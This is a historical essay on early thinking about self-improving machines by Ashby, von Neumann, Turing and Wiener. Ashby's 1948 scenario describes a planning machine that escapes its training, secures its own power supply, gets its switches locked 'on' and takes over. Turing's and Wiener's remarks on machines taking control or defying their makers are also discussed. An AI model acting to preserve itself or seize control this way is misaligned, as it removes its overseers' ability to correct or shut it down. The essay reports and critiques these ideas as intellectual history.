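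The other was a developed form of the homeostat. It would need to be told only when it had made an illegal move and when a game had ended in checkmate. It would begin with more or less random moves and play terribly, then drop the lines of play that lost and keep those that won. Eventually it might play with a depth of strategy "beyond that of the man who designed it".

Ashby conceded too much to the Lovelace objection here. A computer that applies its designer's rules to millions of positions can beat him, because he can't examine so many. Whether a machine can learn depends on its program as well as its wiring. A computer can play its thousandth game better than its first if its program records its results and adjusts its rules, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program later did on an ordinary IBM computer.

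Ashby returned to the question in 1952. His work that year included a contribution to the Macy conference about a mechanical chess player and a paper in a philosophy journal, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?" (Asaro 1999, *Bibliography*). Roger Conant, who had written with Ashby and later edited a collection of his papers, outlines the argument in his introduction to the collection's chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*.

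Besides chess, the paper addressed the argument from design, a traditional argument for the existence of God, which assumes that nothing can show more design than its maker gave it. Ashby replied that a machine can show more design than its designer supplied if it can take in information from its own experience, because its surroundings then provide the additional design. In Conant's summary, the machine's true designer is the person who built it together with the environment that sends it information.

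This answer is stronger than the telephone example because it explains where the additional selection comes from. The chess machine receives a little information from every game it loses, much as the furnace receives energy from coal, and over thousands of games the total can exceed what its builder knew about chess. Ashby could therefore accept that everything in a machine must come from somewhere and deny only that it must all come from the designer.

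By the time Conant's collection appeared in 1981, programs had regularly beaten the people who wrote them. Conant mentions one that had just defeated the world backgammon champion.

### Could the search ever finish?

A machine that tries possibilities at random will eventually find an answer, but the search may take longer than the age of the universe. Ashby considered this the most important objection to his method, and the second half of the 1956 paper is about it.

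He illustrated the difficulty with a chessboard on which each side has ten men, each with about six possible moves. To find the best next two moves, allowing for two replies, he calculated that a machine would have to examine about 6⁴⁰ possibilities. At a million a second, this would take nearly a billion billion years. The calculation is wrong for chess, because it lets all ten men move at once. A player moves one man at a time and so has about 60 choices each turn. Four turns give 60⁴, or about 13 million, sequences, which the same machine could examine in 13 seconds. The difficulty is still real, because looking ten moves ahead for each side would take the machine more than ten thousand billion billion years.

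The first of several remedies Ashby proposed was to search in a model instead of the real thing. In the 1840s, the astronomers Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams worked out on paper where an unknown planet must be to account for irregularities in the path of Uranus. They located Neptune in a few months, whereas a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. If a machine is solving economic problems, using a model also means that nobody has to live through the failed trials, an advantage Ashby did not mention.

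The second remedy was to use whatever limits the problem already has. Four separate chair legs can move in 24 independent ways, but only six once they are joined in a chair. Past experience also rules out whole regions of the search. The most helpful limit is continuity, which means that a small change in a design makes only a small change in the result. An engineer who wants a stronger aircraft can then move step by step towards the best design and ignore most of the alternatives. Ashby thought that evolution had depended on continuity. The training of present-day neural networks also depends on it, adjusting each of a huge number of settings slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

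He added that chess lacks continuity, since moving a rook by one square can turn a good position into a lost one. He therefore considered it a misleading test for a mechanical brain and expected more natural problems to be easier. Chess turned out to be the easier problem. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, when no machine could plan an economy or tidy a kitchen.

Ashby had the most hope for the third remedy, which was to solve a problem one part at a time. Suppose an answer has a thousand components and each has a hundred possible values. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and testing them all at one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. A machine a million million times faster would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. But if the machine can test each component separately, it needs at most 100 trials per component, or 100,000 in all, which would take a little more than a day at one a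 second.

The machine can make this saving only if it can detect when an individual component is right. For example, if each wheel of a combination lock clicks at the correct digit, a thief can open the lock in a few minutes, but if the lock gives no sign until every digit is correct, he has to try all the combinations. Ashby believed that social and economic systems often break up into parts that hardly affect one another, at least for a time, though he admitted that nobody had studied the question properly. His own examples make this doubtful. They include the best ratio of coal to oil, the annual investment in heavy industry and the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers, and changing any of these could easily alter the best choice for the others.

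He also worked out the shortest time a search could take. If every trial rules out half of the remaining possibilities, a machine can find one answer among a million in 20 steps, and one among 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations in only about 6,644. But the machine would need an informant who could answer the right question at each step. Ashby claimed only that the true time for any particular problem lies somewhere between the two extremes, and that whether his method could work was "still open". That was fair, since he had not shown how to build a machine that exceeds its designer, only that enormous numbers of possibilities do not by themselves rule one out.

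### What Ashby expected of a planning machine

Even with a faster search, the designer still sets the goal. In the economic example, he names the three conditions, and the machine will accept any society that meets them, including one he would hate. A government could, for example, reduce unemployment by conscripting everyone out of work. The machine may be better than its designer at finding ways to reach the goal, but the Lovelace objection still holds to the extent that the goal comes from him.

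At the end of "The Electronic Brain", Ashby had doubted that a machine would keep the goal its designer gave it. He imagined feeding statistics and scientific facts to a far more powerful successor to the homeostat so that it could work on the world's political and economic problems. It would issue long, intricate instructions that would seem "rather meaningless to those who had to obey them" but would gradually resolve the problems, using natural laws that people did not yet understand.

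He saw at least two disadvantages. The first was that the machine would have a temperament. Its builders would have to fix many details arbitrarily, such as the voltage on its vacuum tubes, and these choices would affect everything it did. One machine might meet every problem with immediate violent activity, while another might go on collecting information for as long as any doubt remained. The designer could not avoid giving it some temperament, and the results would be too complex for him to understand.

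The second, and "perhaps the most serious danger", was selfishness. The machine would judge an action by the feedback it received, not by whether the action helped people. Its makers would train it heavily at first to act for their benefit, but Ashby thought that if it really developed its own powers, it was "bound eventually to recover from this".

The machine would then begin to give orders that favoured itself. It would attend to power supplies and the price of tubes, because these affected it directly. By this stage the world would depend on it for advanced planning, so people would accept its suggestions to bury it deep underground for safety and lock its power switches in the "on" position. It would also plan the national budget and assign more and more of it to its own development. Among so many directives, people might not notice that automatic factories were to deliver tubes straight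 into its repair equipment, or that it was to draw power from its own atomic reactors. They might not realise that it had already decided it no longer needed its human attendants.

As in Butler, the machine takes over because people come to depend on it, but Ashby added that it directs its own improvement. The weakest part of his argument is the claim that the machine will recover from its training. The homeostat can change its wiring, but it can't change the limits that trigger the rewiring, so its goal stays fixed. Ashby could have reached much the same ending without that claim, because a machine that kept the same unemployment target would still be more likely to meet it if it had reliable power and nobody could switch it off.

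Ashby first published this account in December 1948, more than two years before Turing told an audience to expect machines to take control. It is less clear that he was afraid. The only safeguard he discussed was the early training, which he expected to fail, and he did not suggest leaving the machine unbuilt. He asked how it would all end and answered that "the simplest way to find out is to make the thing and see". An Australian magazine, Radio Science (1949), reprinted the article that June and billed it as "highly controversial", but chose the sentence about a machine outplaying its master for the heading. In the 1956 paper, Ashby proposed a machine for the same kind of social planning, called the need for solutions a matter of some urgency, and did not mention selfishness.

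## Can a machine build a machine more complex than itself?

Hall had denied that a machine could build anything more complex than itself, but Ashby's answer was about choosing rather than building. John von Neumann took up the question of building in 1948. His group in Princeton was building one of the early computers, and he wanted general principles for designing machines far more complicated than any that existed.

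Von Neumann tried out his ideas on a few friends in June 1948, presented them at a symposium that September, and developed them in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The lectures appeared only after his death, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which his colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed. By then the tape recording had disappeared, and the typescript had gaps and unintelligible passages. Burks kept von Neumann's phrasing where he could but often had to use his own words, so the exact wording of the lectures is uncertain in places.

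### The puzzle

Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that two opposite statements can both seem obvious. One, drawn from factories, is that a machine must be more complicated than its products, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. An automaton, his word for any machine that runs by itself, seems to need a complete description of whatever it builds and equipment to carry that description out, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before. The other is that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over long periods, have evolved from much simpler ancestors.

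He considered the reply that a gene needs to supply only a few cues, because it works inside an organism that already exists. That might explain how a parent has a child, but not how evolution began with simple things in lifeless surroundings.

Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how involved an object's operations are. Even a simple-looking object is highly complicated in this sense if it can do very difficult things. He admitted that the idea was vague and that nobody knew how to measure it, and he counted parts when he needed a number.

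Biologists understood too little about organisms to settle the matter, so von Neumann designed a machine on paper. It floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts, picks up the ones it needs and joins them together. He relied on common sense to choose the parts, since parts as elaborate as whole organisms would leave nothing to explain, and starting from single atoms would entangle the designer in physics. He thought that about a dozen kinds would be enough. In June 1948 he had described eight: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a device that welds parts together and one that cuts them apart. He ignored fuel and did not ask how anyone would make the parts. He said this threw out half the problem, "and it may be the more important half".

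### A machine that reproduces

A machine that could duplicate any object it examined could reproduce by examining a copy of itself. Von Neumann preferred a machine that worked from a written description. He took the idea from Turing, who in the 1930s had described a universal computing machine that could do the work of any other computing machine, given a description of it. Turing's machine only produced marks on a tape, however, and von Neumann wanted one that produced machines.

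He proposed writing the description as a long chain of girders. A short girder sticking out at a joint stands for 1, and a bare joint stands for 0. The chain is made of the same parts as everything else, so a machine that can build with those parts can also make chains.

The design combines three machines:

- The constructor reads a description and builds whatever it describes, using up the description as it goes.
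- The copier takes any description and turns it into two identical ones.
- The controller switches the other two on in turn, ties things together and cuts them loose.

Now suppose an engineer attaches to this combination a description of all three machines. The controller starts the copier, which leaves two descriptions. It then starts the constructor, which uses up one description in building a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller ties the remaining description to the new combination and releases it. The offspring has everything its parent began with, so it can reproduce in turn, although none of the three machines can reproduce by itself. The parent no longer has a description, but Burks points out that it could keep one if the copier left three descriptions instead of two.

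In von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), the published version of his September 1948 lecture, the constructor works first and the copier second, but the outcome is the same.

### Why the machine uses its description twice

If a machine carried a complete description of everything it passed on, that description would have to include a description of itself, because the machine passes on the description too. The second description would have to include a third, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using the description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it. The description therefore has to cover only the three machines, not itself. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, treats this double use as the fundamental feature of the design.

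In von Neumann's later work, machines are patterns on a grid of squares, and a description takes up at least two squares for every square of the machine, plus twelve. A machine of 1,000 squares would need a description of at least 2,012 squares. A machine therefore can't contain its own description, but it can carry the description alongside.

The scheme may still look circular, because the controller handles a description of itself. Von Neumann replied that he had designed all three machines to work with any description, and only afterwards chose which description to attach.

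He also came to see a deeper reason for using descriptions, which is that a description doesn't change while it is being read. To copy a working machine directly, another machine would have to test each part to find its state, and the tests might set the machine going and change the state being recorded.

In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material in living cells. Francis Crick and James Watson published the structure of DNA five years later, and biologists have since found that cells use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner on the same distinction: the genetic code contains "a description of the executive function, not the function itself". Von Neumann thought,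 however, that a natural gene probably gives only general pointers, whereas his machine needed a complete description.

### How the offspring could be more complex

So far the machine has only equalled itself. To see how it could do better, let M stand for the constructor, copier and controller together, D for any other device, and d(...) for a description. If M carries a description of M and D, it builds both and passes the description on:

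M + d(M + D) produces (M + D) + d(M + D)

The offspring includes D, which the parent lacked, so it has more parts and can do more. Its descendants will also have D. Hall was therefore wrong, at least about construction.

But the gain is smaller than it looks. Von Neumann conceded that, on any reasonable view, a description is as complex as the thing it describes. The parent already carried the whole plan of D, which somebody had to write. This raises the Lovelace objection again, and copying alone does not answer it.

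New designs can arise only if the description changes. Von Neumann first considered mutation, meaning a random change to a single part. A change in M itself will usually stop M from reproducing properly. A change in the section of the description that covers M will usually make the offspring sterile. But a change in the section that covers D will give the offspring a slightly different device, and they will pass the difference on. Most such changes would presumably make D worse, but an occasional one might improve it, and M could build the improved version without changing itself. *From Idea to Reality* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought in 1979 that everything biologists had learned since 1948 tended to support this picture, in which evolution extends the instructions and leaves the basic machinery alone.

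In a manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann also mentioned that a machine could include devices that rewrote its description according to what had happened to it. He called this "a step in the right direction" and said it would need a great deal more work. This is the closest he came to self-improvement in the strict sense, because the machine would use its experience to change the design of its successors. It also fits Ashby's answer to the Lovelace objection, since the extra design would come from the machine's surroundings. Von Neumann promised to say more later, but he left the manuscript unfinished.

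### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann proposed that the answer depends on how complex the first machine is. Below a certain level of complexity, a machine can make only machines simpler than itself, but above that level it can make others that are as complex as itself or more so. A lathe falls below this threshold because it has no equipment for reading and copying plans, while organisms are above it.

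Von Neumann thought that, with one or two dozen kinds of simple part, the minimum number of parts would be "in the millions", though he said he had no good estimate and expected somebody to produce one before long. He told the Illinois audience that above this "critical size", machines building machines, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself.

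The vocabulary probably came from the atomic bomb, which von Neumann had worked on at Los Alamos. Good later wrote of a "critical size" for thinking machines. Nobody can be sure that "explosive" was von Neumann's own word, because of the state of the typescript, but the idea was certainly his, since *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* also says that complication above the minimum level can sustain itself and even increase.

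Later work cast doubt on the figure of millions as a minimum for reproduction in general. In 1957, as *From Idea to Reality* recounts, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose made two shapes of wooden block that could hook together in two different ways. When he shook separate blocks in a narrow channel, they never joined. But if he first put in a linked pair, it tilted the blocks that bumped into it so that they linked in the same way, soon producing more pairs like the original.

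Von Neumann would not have counted Penrose's pairs as self-reproducing machines. He required such machines to be able to pass on mutations, which excluded growing crystals, though they also reproduce in a sense. The pairs could make only more pairs, whereas von Neumann's machine could build anything that could be described and made from its parts. Even so, his threshold can apply only to versatile builders of that kind.

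A bigger problem with the word "explosive" is that reproduction and mutation do not guarantee any growth in complexity. Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian scientist, found this in experiments he began on graph paper and continued from 1953 on the computer at von Neumann's institute. He filled a row of squares with whole numbers that copied themselves according to a fixed rule. A 3, for example, put another 3 three squares to its right. When the rule sent two numbers to the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. The population adapted and settled down, but Barricelli saw that however often his numbers mutated, they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

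Barricelli then changed the rule so that a number could reproduce only with help from another number nearby. Clusters formed that reproduced as groups, repaired damage and acquired parasites. In 1959 and 1960 he made clusters compete for squares by playing a simple board game. Their play improved in several runs, but not consistently, and in at least one run a parasite stopped the progress. Barricelli's numbers were much cruder than von Neumann's machine and could copy themselves only because he had built copying into the rules. Still, his results suggest that most of the difficulty lies in meeting the condition "if properly arranged".

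### What von Neumann proved

The 1952 manuscript sets out five questions. Can an automaton carry out every possible logical operation? Can one automaton build another? Can a single automaton build all others? Can an automaton build a copy of itself? And can automata that build automata progress to more complicated and more efficient types?

Turing had answered yes to the first question. Von Neumann set out to prove that the answer to the next three was also yes, using the grid of squares that his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, had suggested. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present one and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann's design contained several serious errors, and he had not quite finished the part that reads the description. Burks corrected the errors and completed the design. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the machine and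 its description would occupy about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the time, and the first working version, somewhat simplified, did not appear until 1995.

The result is therefore sound, though it concerns an artificial world in which parts are freely available and never wear out. It shows that a machine building its equal is logically possible, but not that anyone could make such a machine from metal.

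Von Neumann offered only a few remarks on the last question. He thought that a useful answer needed a clearer definition of "efficiency". The threshold also remained a conjecture. He could not measure complication, and he acknowledged that his methods could not show whether a design was the smallest possible.

A more complex machine is also not necessarily more intelligent. If D is a device for making screws, adding it gives the offspring more parts and another ability but no better judgement. M builds whatever its description specifies, whether the design is good or bad. Von Neumann had removed one obstacle to self-improvement, the belief that a machine could not build anything more complex than itself, but how a machine might come up with a better design was a separate problem. Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, connected construction and design in a 1957 lecture about workshops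 that could reproduce themselves. He hoped that they might also make computers, and that this could be a way to evolve an artificial intelligence better than people at invention and mathematics.

### Did von Neumann warn of anything?

Von Neumann is the first scientist on lukeprog's timeline of warnings, but he gave no hint of alarm when he described machines that could build ever more capable machines. He treated the possibility as an interesting property of complicated systems, and he hoped that reproduction and evolution would yield automata able to solve difficult practical problems.

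In 1956 Edward F. Moore, an American mathematician, proposed machines he called "artificial living plants". They would live on sunlight, air, water and soil, multiply along coasts and in deserts, and supply their owners with valuable materials. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he advised against giving such a machine the ability to evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". This was a warning about machines that change as they reproduce, although Moore made it in passing.

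Von Neumann did publish a different kind of warning in *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 article for *Fortune*. He wrote that the world was in a "rapidly maturing crisis" because technology had outgrown the space and political organisation available for it. He discussed nuclear energy, automation and climate control, and the danger he described was what nations might do with such powerful tools. He recommended patience, flexibility and judgement rather than an attempt to hold back progress.

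Writers on artificial intelligence more often cite a remark that von Neumann never published. After von Neumann died in February 1957, Ulam wrote a long memoir, *John von Neumann* (1958), for a mathematical journal. One sentence in it mentions a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

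In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving smoothly, and often becomes infinite. On the next page, Ulam says that von Neumann used his knowledge of history to predict events by "a sort of analytic continuation", a way of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. A singularity can block that method. If von Neumann had this in mind, he may have meant that the future would become impossible to predict from the past, not necessarily that it would be disastrous.

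The sentence is weak evidence for anything more definite. Ulam gives no date, does not say which of them used the word "singularity", and is summarising rather than quoting. Others have still treated the words as von Neumann's. In *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, Robert Smith points out that a *Forbes* article attributed the sentence to von Neumann in 1958, a year after his death.

The memoir does not connect the conversation with self-reproducing machines or machine intelligence. Vernor Vinge, who made "singularity" a common term for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, cited the passage in 1993 and acknowledged that von Neumann seemed to have been talking about ordinary technical progress. Von Neumann was also not always right about where events were leading. Ulam recalls that von Neumann predicted the course of the Second World War remarkably well, but thought another calamity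 extremely likely almost as soon as the war ended.

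## What did Turing mean by machines taking control?

At the end of a talk in about 1951, Alan Turing said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", a more alarming prediction than von Neumann's. Some readers take this as a serious forecast and others as a joke. The talk was about a computer that people would teach much as they teach a child, a plan Turing had been working on since at least 1948.

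### Educating an unorganised machine

In 1948 Turing wrote a report, *Intelligent Machinery*, for the National Physical Laboratory, where he had designed a computer called the ACE. He argued that human intelligence develops only with suitable education, and he looked for a way to educate a machine. He would start with an "unorganised machine", whose parts are not arranged for any particular task. He suggested that a baby's cortex is such a machine.

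The teacher has two signals, pleasure and pain. The machine's present situation, any incoming signal and what Turing called its character together determine what it does next. Some of this character varies at random. A pleasure signal tends to fix the character as it is, while a pain signal tends to break it up, so that settled features change or begin to vary again. In Ashby's homeostat a fixed electrical limit triggered the random changes, whereas in Turing's design a teacher decides what counts as working. Turing taught one such machine until its organisation was similar to the ACE's.

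Turing's later experiments were less encouraging. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", he reported that he had taught one machine a few things, but that his method was "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success. In a BBC discussion in January 1952, he said that his machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching.

The 1950 paper gives one reason why rewards and punishments are a slow way to teach. If a teacher can only reward or punish, the amount of information he passes on can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments he gives. In Turing's example, a child who had to guess the words of a poem, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, through which the teacher could give the machine orders in some language.

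### The machine in the 1951 talk

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) questioned the common belief that "You cannot make a machine to think for you." According to the philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), Turing gave the talk in about 1951 on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester.

The machine Turing described would spend most of its time playing chess, Go and perhaps bridge, and would exchange typed remarks with its teacher. Its memory would be a chronological list of every statement it had made or received and every move it had played. It would also keep several "indexes of experiences". One might list words alphabetically with the times they had occurred, and another might list patterns of stones on a Go board.

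When the machine had to make a choice, it would look up the features of its present situation in these indexes to find what it had done in similar situations and whether the result had been good or bad. If the past cases disagreed, it could do whatever had the most votes in its favour. Turing thought even this crude rule would allow progress, since engineers sometimes solve problems with equally crude rules of thumb.

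The teacher would press one of two keys, for pleasure or pain, to show the machine whether a result was good or bad. Later the machine would also treat other things as good or bad because they had often come with one of these signals. For example, it might learn to treat certain angry remarks as so ominous that the teacher no longer needed to "apply the cane".

Turing also gave each machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to use in its choices, so that experience would not completely determine its behaviour. An experimenter could then steer a machine by secretly fixing some of the digits. If he fixed ten choices, each between two options, about one machine in 1,024 (2¹⁰) with an unaltered tape would make the same choices by luck and should develop about as well. Fixing the digits therefore saves the experimenter a long search, but it doesn't give the machine an ability it could not have reached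 alone. Turing admitted that he could not make this argument exact, because "degree of development" is subjective.

Turing was more worried about another kind of cheating. An engineer could arrange the lessons so that they assembled a structure he had planned, which Turing thought almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. To rule this out, Turing proposed a teacher who knew no details of how the machine worked. The engineer could return the machine to an earlier state and ask for the lessons again, but he could not teach. A machine's success under these conditions would answer the Lovelace objection much as Ashby had.

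### How control would pass to the machines

At the end of the talk, Turing asked his audience to assume that such machines were possible and to consider the consequences. He expected religious opposition, and opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He said the intellectuals were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. In another printed version of the talk, this work includes trying to understand what the machines are trying to say.

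Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits". He concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler described in *Erewhon*.

In Turing's account, the machines overtake humans through learning and conversation. He did not explain why it mattered that they would not die, but presumably a machine could keep adding to its experience indefinitely, whereas each human generation has to start its education again. In the talk, Turing did not describe a machine redesigning itself or designing a better successor, an idea that I. J. Good, who had worked with him during the war, later made central.

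The machines would still improve themselves in ways that go beyond storing facts, although their basic design would stay the same. Turing expected an advanced machine to record its own earlier states, so that it would "remember what its thoughts had been". It might add new kinds of index based on patterns it found in the old ones. It would probably also examine its own rule for settling conflicts between past cases and work out a better one. In the 1952 discussion, he hoped for a "snowball effect", in which a machine that learned one thing would also be learning how to learn.

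Because digital computers are universal machines, one with enough storage and speed could become much more capable through changes to its program alone. Turing acknowledged in 1950 that a learning machine must have some rules that never change, and he compared them to the Constitution of the United States. But the rules that do change can become far more elaborate than the fixed ones.

The argument has two large gaps. Turing gave no reason to think that machines would overtake people quickly, and his own experiments had gone slowly. He also did not explain why more intelligent machines would end up in charge. His reference to *Erewhon* suggests that they would gain power as people came to depend on them, as Butler's machines do, but Turing did not say whether he meant this. He also did not say what would happen to the teacher's two keys, whereas Ashby had at least asked whether a powerful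 machine would keep the aims its makers had trained into it.

### The broadcast of May 1951

Turing was more cautious in *Can Digital Computers Think?* The BBC broadcast it on 15 May 1951 as the third of five talks by British computer pioneers on the Third Programme, a highbrow radio service. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, cites an estimate that a typical programme on the service had about 90,000 listeners. He finds that the speakers, with Turing something of an exception, repeatedly assured listeners that the work was not leading to "electronic brains". The physicist Douglas Hartree, for instance, had told them that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly".

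Turing agreed that this described how people were using computers, but not how they could use them. A person who gives a machine orders doesn't have to know what they will lead to, just as a gardener doesn't have to understand germination to grow a plant from a seed. If the result was interesting and nobody had expected it, he was inclined to say the machine had originated something.

Turing acknowledged that imitating a brain would probably take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, unless storage methods improved, and that nobody knew how to write the program. He compared the task to writing a book about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, without enough paper and without knowing what to write.

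Turing then discussed what he called the irrational arguments against thinking machines, meaning that many people disliked the idea. He could see why, since a thinking machine might be more intelligent than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

Turing added that pigs or rats might also overtake people one day, but that nobody worries about it because it would take millions of years. The danger from machines was "much closer" and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it could certainly cause anxiety. Speakers on the subject usually ended with "a grain of comfort", some human quality that no machine could ever imitate. Turing said he could offer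 no such comfort because he did not believe any such limit existed.

In this broadcast, Turing spoke only of machines becoming more intelligent than people and of the humiliation that would follow, not of machines taking control. A thousand years is a very loose upper limit. It does not conflict with his remark that machines would soon outstrip people once machine thinking had started, because that start could still be far away.

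Turing's nearer dates were for a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation, not for machines taking control. In 1950 he thought that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. In the broadcast he again expected success by the end of the century. When Max Newman, a Manchester mathematician, asked him in 1952 how long it would take for a machine to "stand any chance with no questions barred", he answered "at least 100 years". This was a harder test, so he may not have changed his mind.

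Turing may have had a practical reason to be careful on air. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes a BBC producer who met him in 1950 and found him reluctant to talk along the lines of that year's paper. The producer suspected that a bad reception had made him "excessively cautious". But the date of the other talk is uncertain, so we can't tell whether Turing toned down his view in May 1951 or became bolder afterwards.

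### A forecast or a joke?

*Mocking AI Panic* (Proudfoot, 2015) describes Turing's attitude to fears of runaway machines as "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge". *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) presents him more firmly as a satirist of both hopes and fears, who mentioned *Erewhon* to signal irony.

Turing joked about the subject. He called his theory heretical and hoped that society had become more tolerant since Galileo's time. In 1949 he told *The Times* that a sonnet written by a machine would be "better appreciated by another machine". In the 1950 paper, he wrote that people who found the consequences of thinking machines too dreadful needed consolation more than argument, and might find consolation in the transmigration of souls. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of that paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

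The case that Turing was being ironic is weaker when his two 1951 talks are read separately. The Oxford University Press article connects *Erewhon* with the pig and the rat, but Turing mentioned the novel in one talk and the animals in the other. Both articles also quote the line about the animals as mockery and leave out what follows, where he says that the danger from machines is much closer. In the full passage, he uses the animals to show that another species could in principle overtake people, and then to contrast the timescales of the two dangers. The Oxford article also reports that Turing called the prospect "remote" but leaves out "not astronomically remote".

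In a more specific version of the ironic reading, Turing was aiming at intellectuals who feared for their standing. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he predicted that the "masters" who planned a computer's work might refuse to let it take over their jobs, and might protect themselves with "well chosen gibberish". In the 1948 report, he said that intellectual people were as unwilling as anyone to admit that mankind could have rivals, and had more to lose, and he made a similar point in 1950. The 1951 joke fits this pattern well, because in it the intellectuals keep their jobs only by struggling to keep up with the machines.

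This reading explains whom Turing was teasing, but it does not make his prediction a joke, because the satire works only if machines really can outdo intellectuals. The reading also fits the broadcast less well, since there the whole species is humbled. Denis Williams, who knew Turing at King's College, Cambridge, recalled that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled", and the two talks are easiest to understand as a mixture of both.

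Turing was probably serious when he said that machines could surpass people, because he defended the claim for years and in several settings. He argued much less for the claim that they would take control, which he made in a single sentence with a reference to a satirical novel. That sentence is also hard to call a warning, because he proposed no safeguard beyond the power switch and never suggested that anyone should stop. In 1950 he had hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", and he ended the broadcast by saying that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they themselves think.

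## What did Norbert Wiener warn of, and how good was Arthur Samuel's reply?

Norbert Wiener gave the dangers of automatic machines far more attention than Turing did. He wrote about them from 1948 until his death in 1964 and tried to work out what people should do about them. In the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics*, Wiener said the social dangers he had described in the first edition had since "risen well above the horizon". His main evidence was a computer program that had learned to play checkers (draughts) better than its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel thought Wiener had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

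### The unpublished essay of 1949

In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, invited Wiener to describe "what the ultimate machine age is likely to be". Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener* says that Markel was dissatisfied with the first draft and asked for another, but the newspaper never published the article. According to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, Markel then wanted to combine the two drafts, but Wiener declined because it would take too much co-ordination. The article, *The Machine Age* (1949), stayed in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found it in December 2012, so writers who repeated Wiener's warnings before then must have found them elsewhere.

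Wiener drew on old stories about genies in bottles. He thought people with the power to make their wishes come true were more likely to use it stupidly than intelligently. He warned that machines would do what people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do". He also predicted that factories with almost no employees would bring an industrial revolution "of unmitigated cruelty". As Vice reported when the essay came to light, he added that the more independence people gave a learning machine, the more it might defy their wishes.

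Wiener had two different worries. One was that a machine, like a genie granting a foolish wish, would do exactly what its master asked. The other was that a machine that changes its own behaviour might stop doing what its master asked. He kept both ideas for the rest of his life, but took some years to work out how they fitted together.

### People who use machines to control people

*The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) was Wiener's popular version of *Cybernetics*, and he revised it considerably in 1954. Steve Heims, who wrote a book about Wiener and von Neumann, writes in his introduction to the revised edition that the first was more political. Wiener had meant it partly as a protest against organisations in which orders only travel down from the top. Heims also quotes a passage Wiener wrote in 1947 for *Cybernetics*, which expresses only "a very slight hope" that the good the new science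 does by helping people understand society will outweigh the harm it does by concentrating power.

Wiener raised the same concern in his reply to Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect information about production, markets and average human psychology and calculate what was most likely to happen. The state that owned it would be the best-informed player in every game and could offer each opponent a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation.

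Dubarle did not expect this soon, because the rules of human affairs change while people are playing. His example was the Gallup Poll's wrong forecast of the 1948 American election. He thought the predictions would be stable only if a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the masses, or if people willingly let a few others decide for them.

Wiener took the danger seriously, but he thought it came from the machine's owners rather than the machine, which he considered "far too crude and imperfect" to control humanity. He feared that a group of people would use such machines to control everybody else, or that leaders would adopt political methods as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He also applied the word "machine" to armies, corporations and government bureaus when they used people as "cogs and levers and rods".

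Wiener wrote that people had been saved from domination "so far" because the machines of the day could not allow for the great range of human behaviour. He had already noticed two ways in which a more capable machine might go wrong.

One of Wiener's warnings concerned learning. He distinguished a constraint, which fixes part of a machine's behaviour permanently, from a preference, which only makes some behaviour more likely. If the builder of a learning chess machine does not include the rules of chess as constraints, he wrote, the machine may change "without notice" into one that does something else entirely. Ashby had feared a similar problem, that a planning machine would eventually recover from its training, but Wiener also named a precaution, which was to build in the essential rules as constraints.

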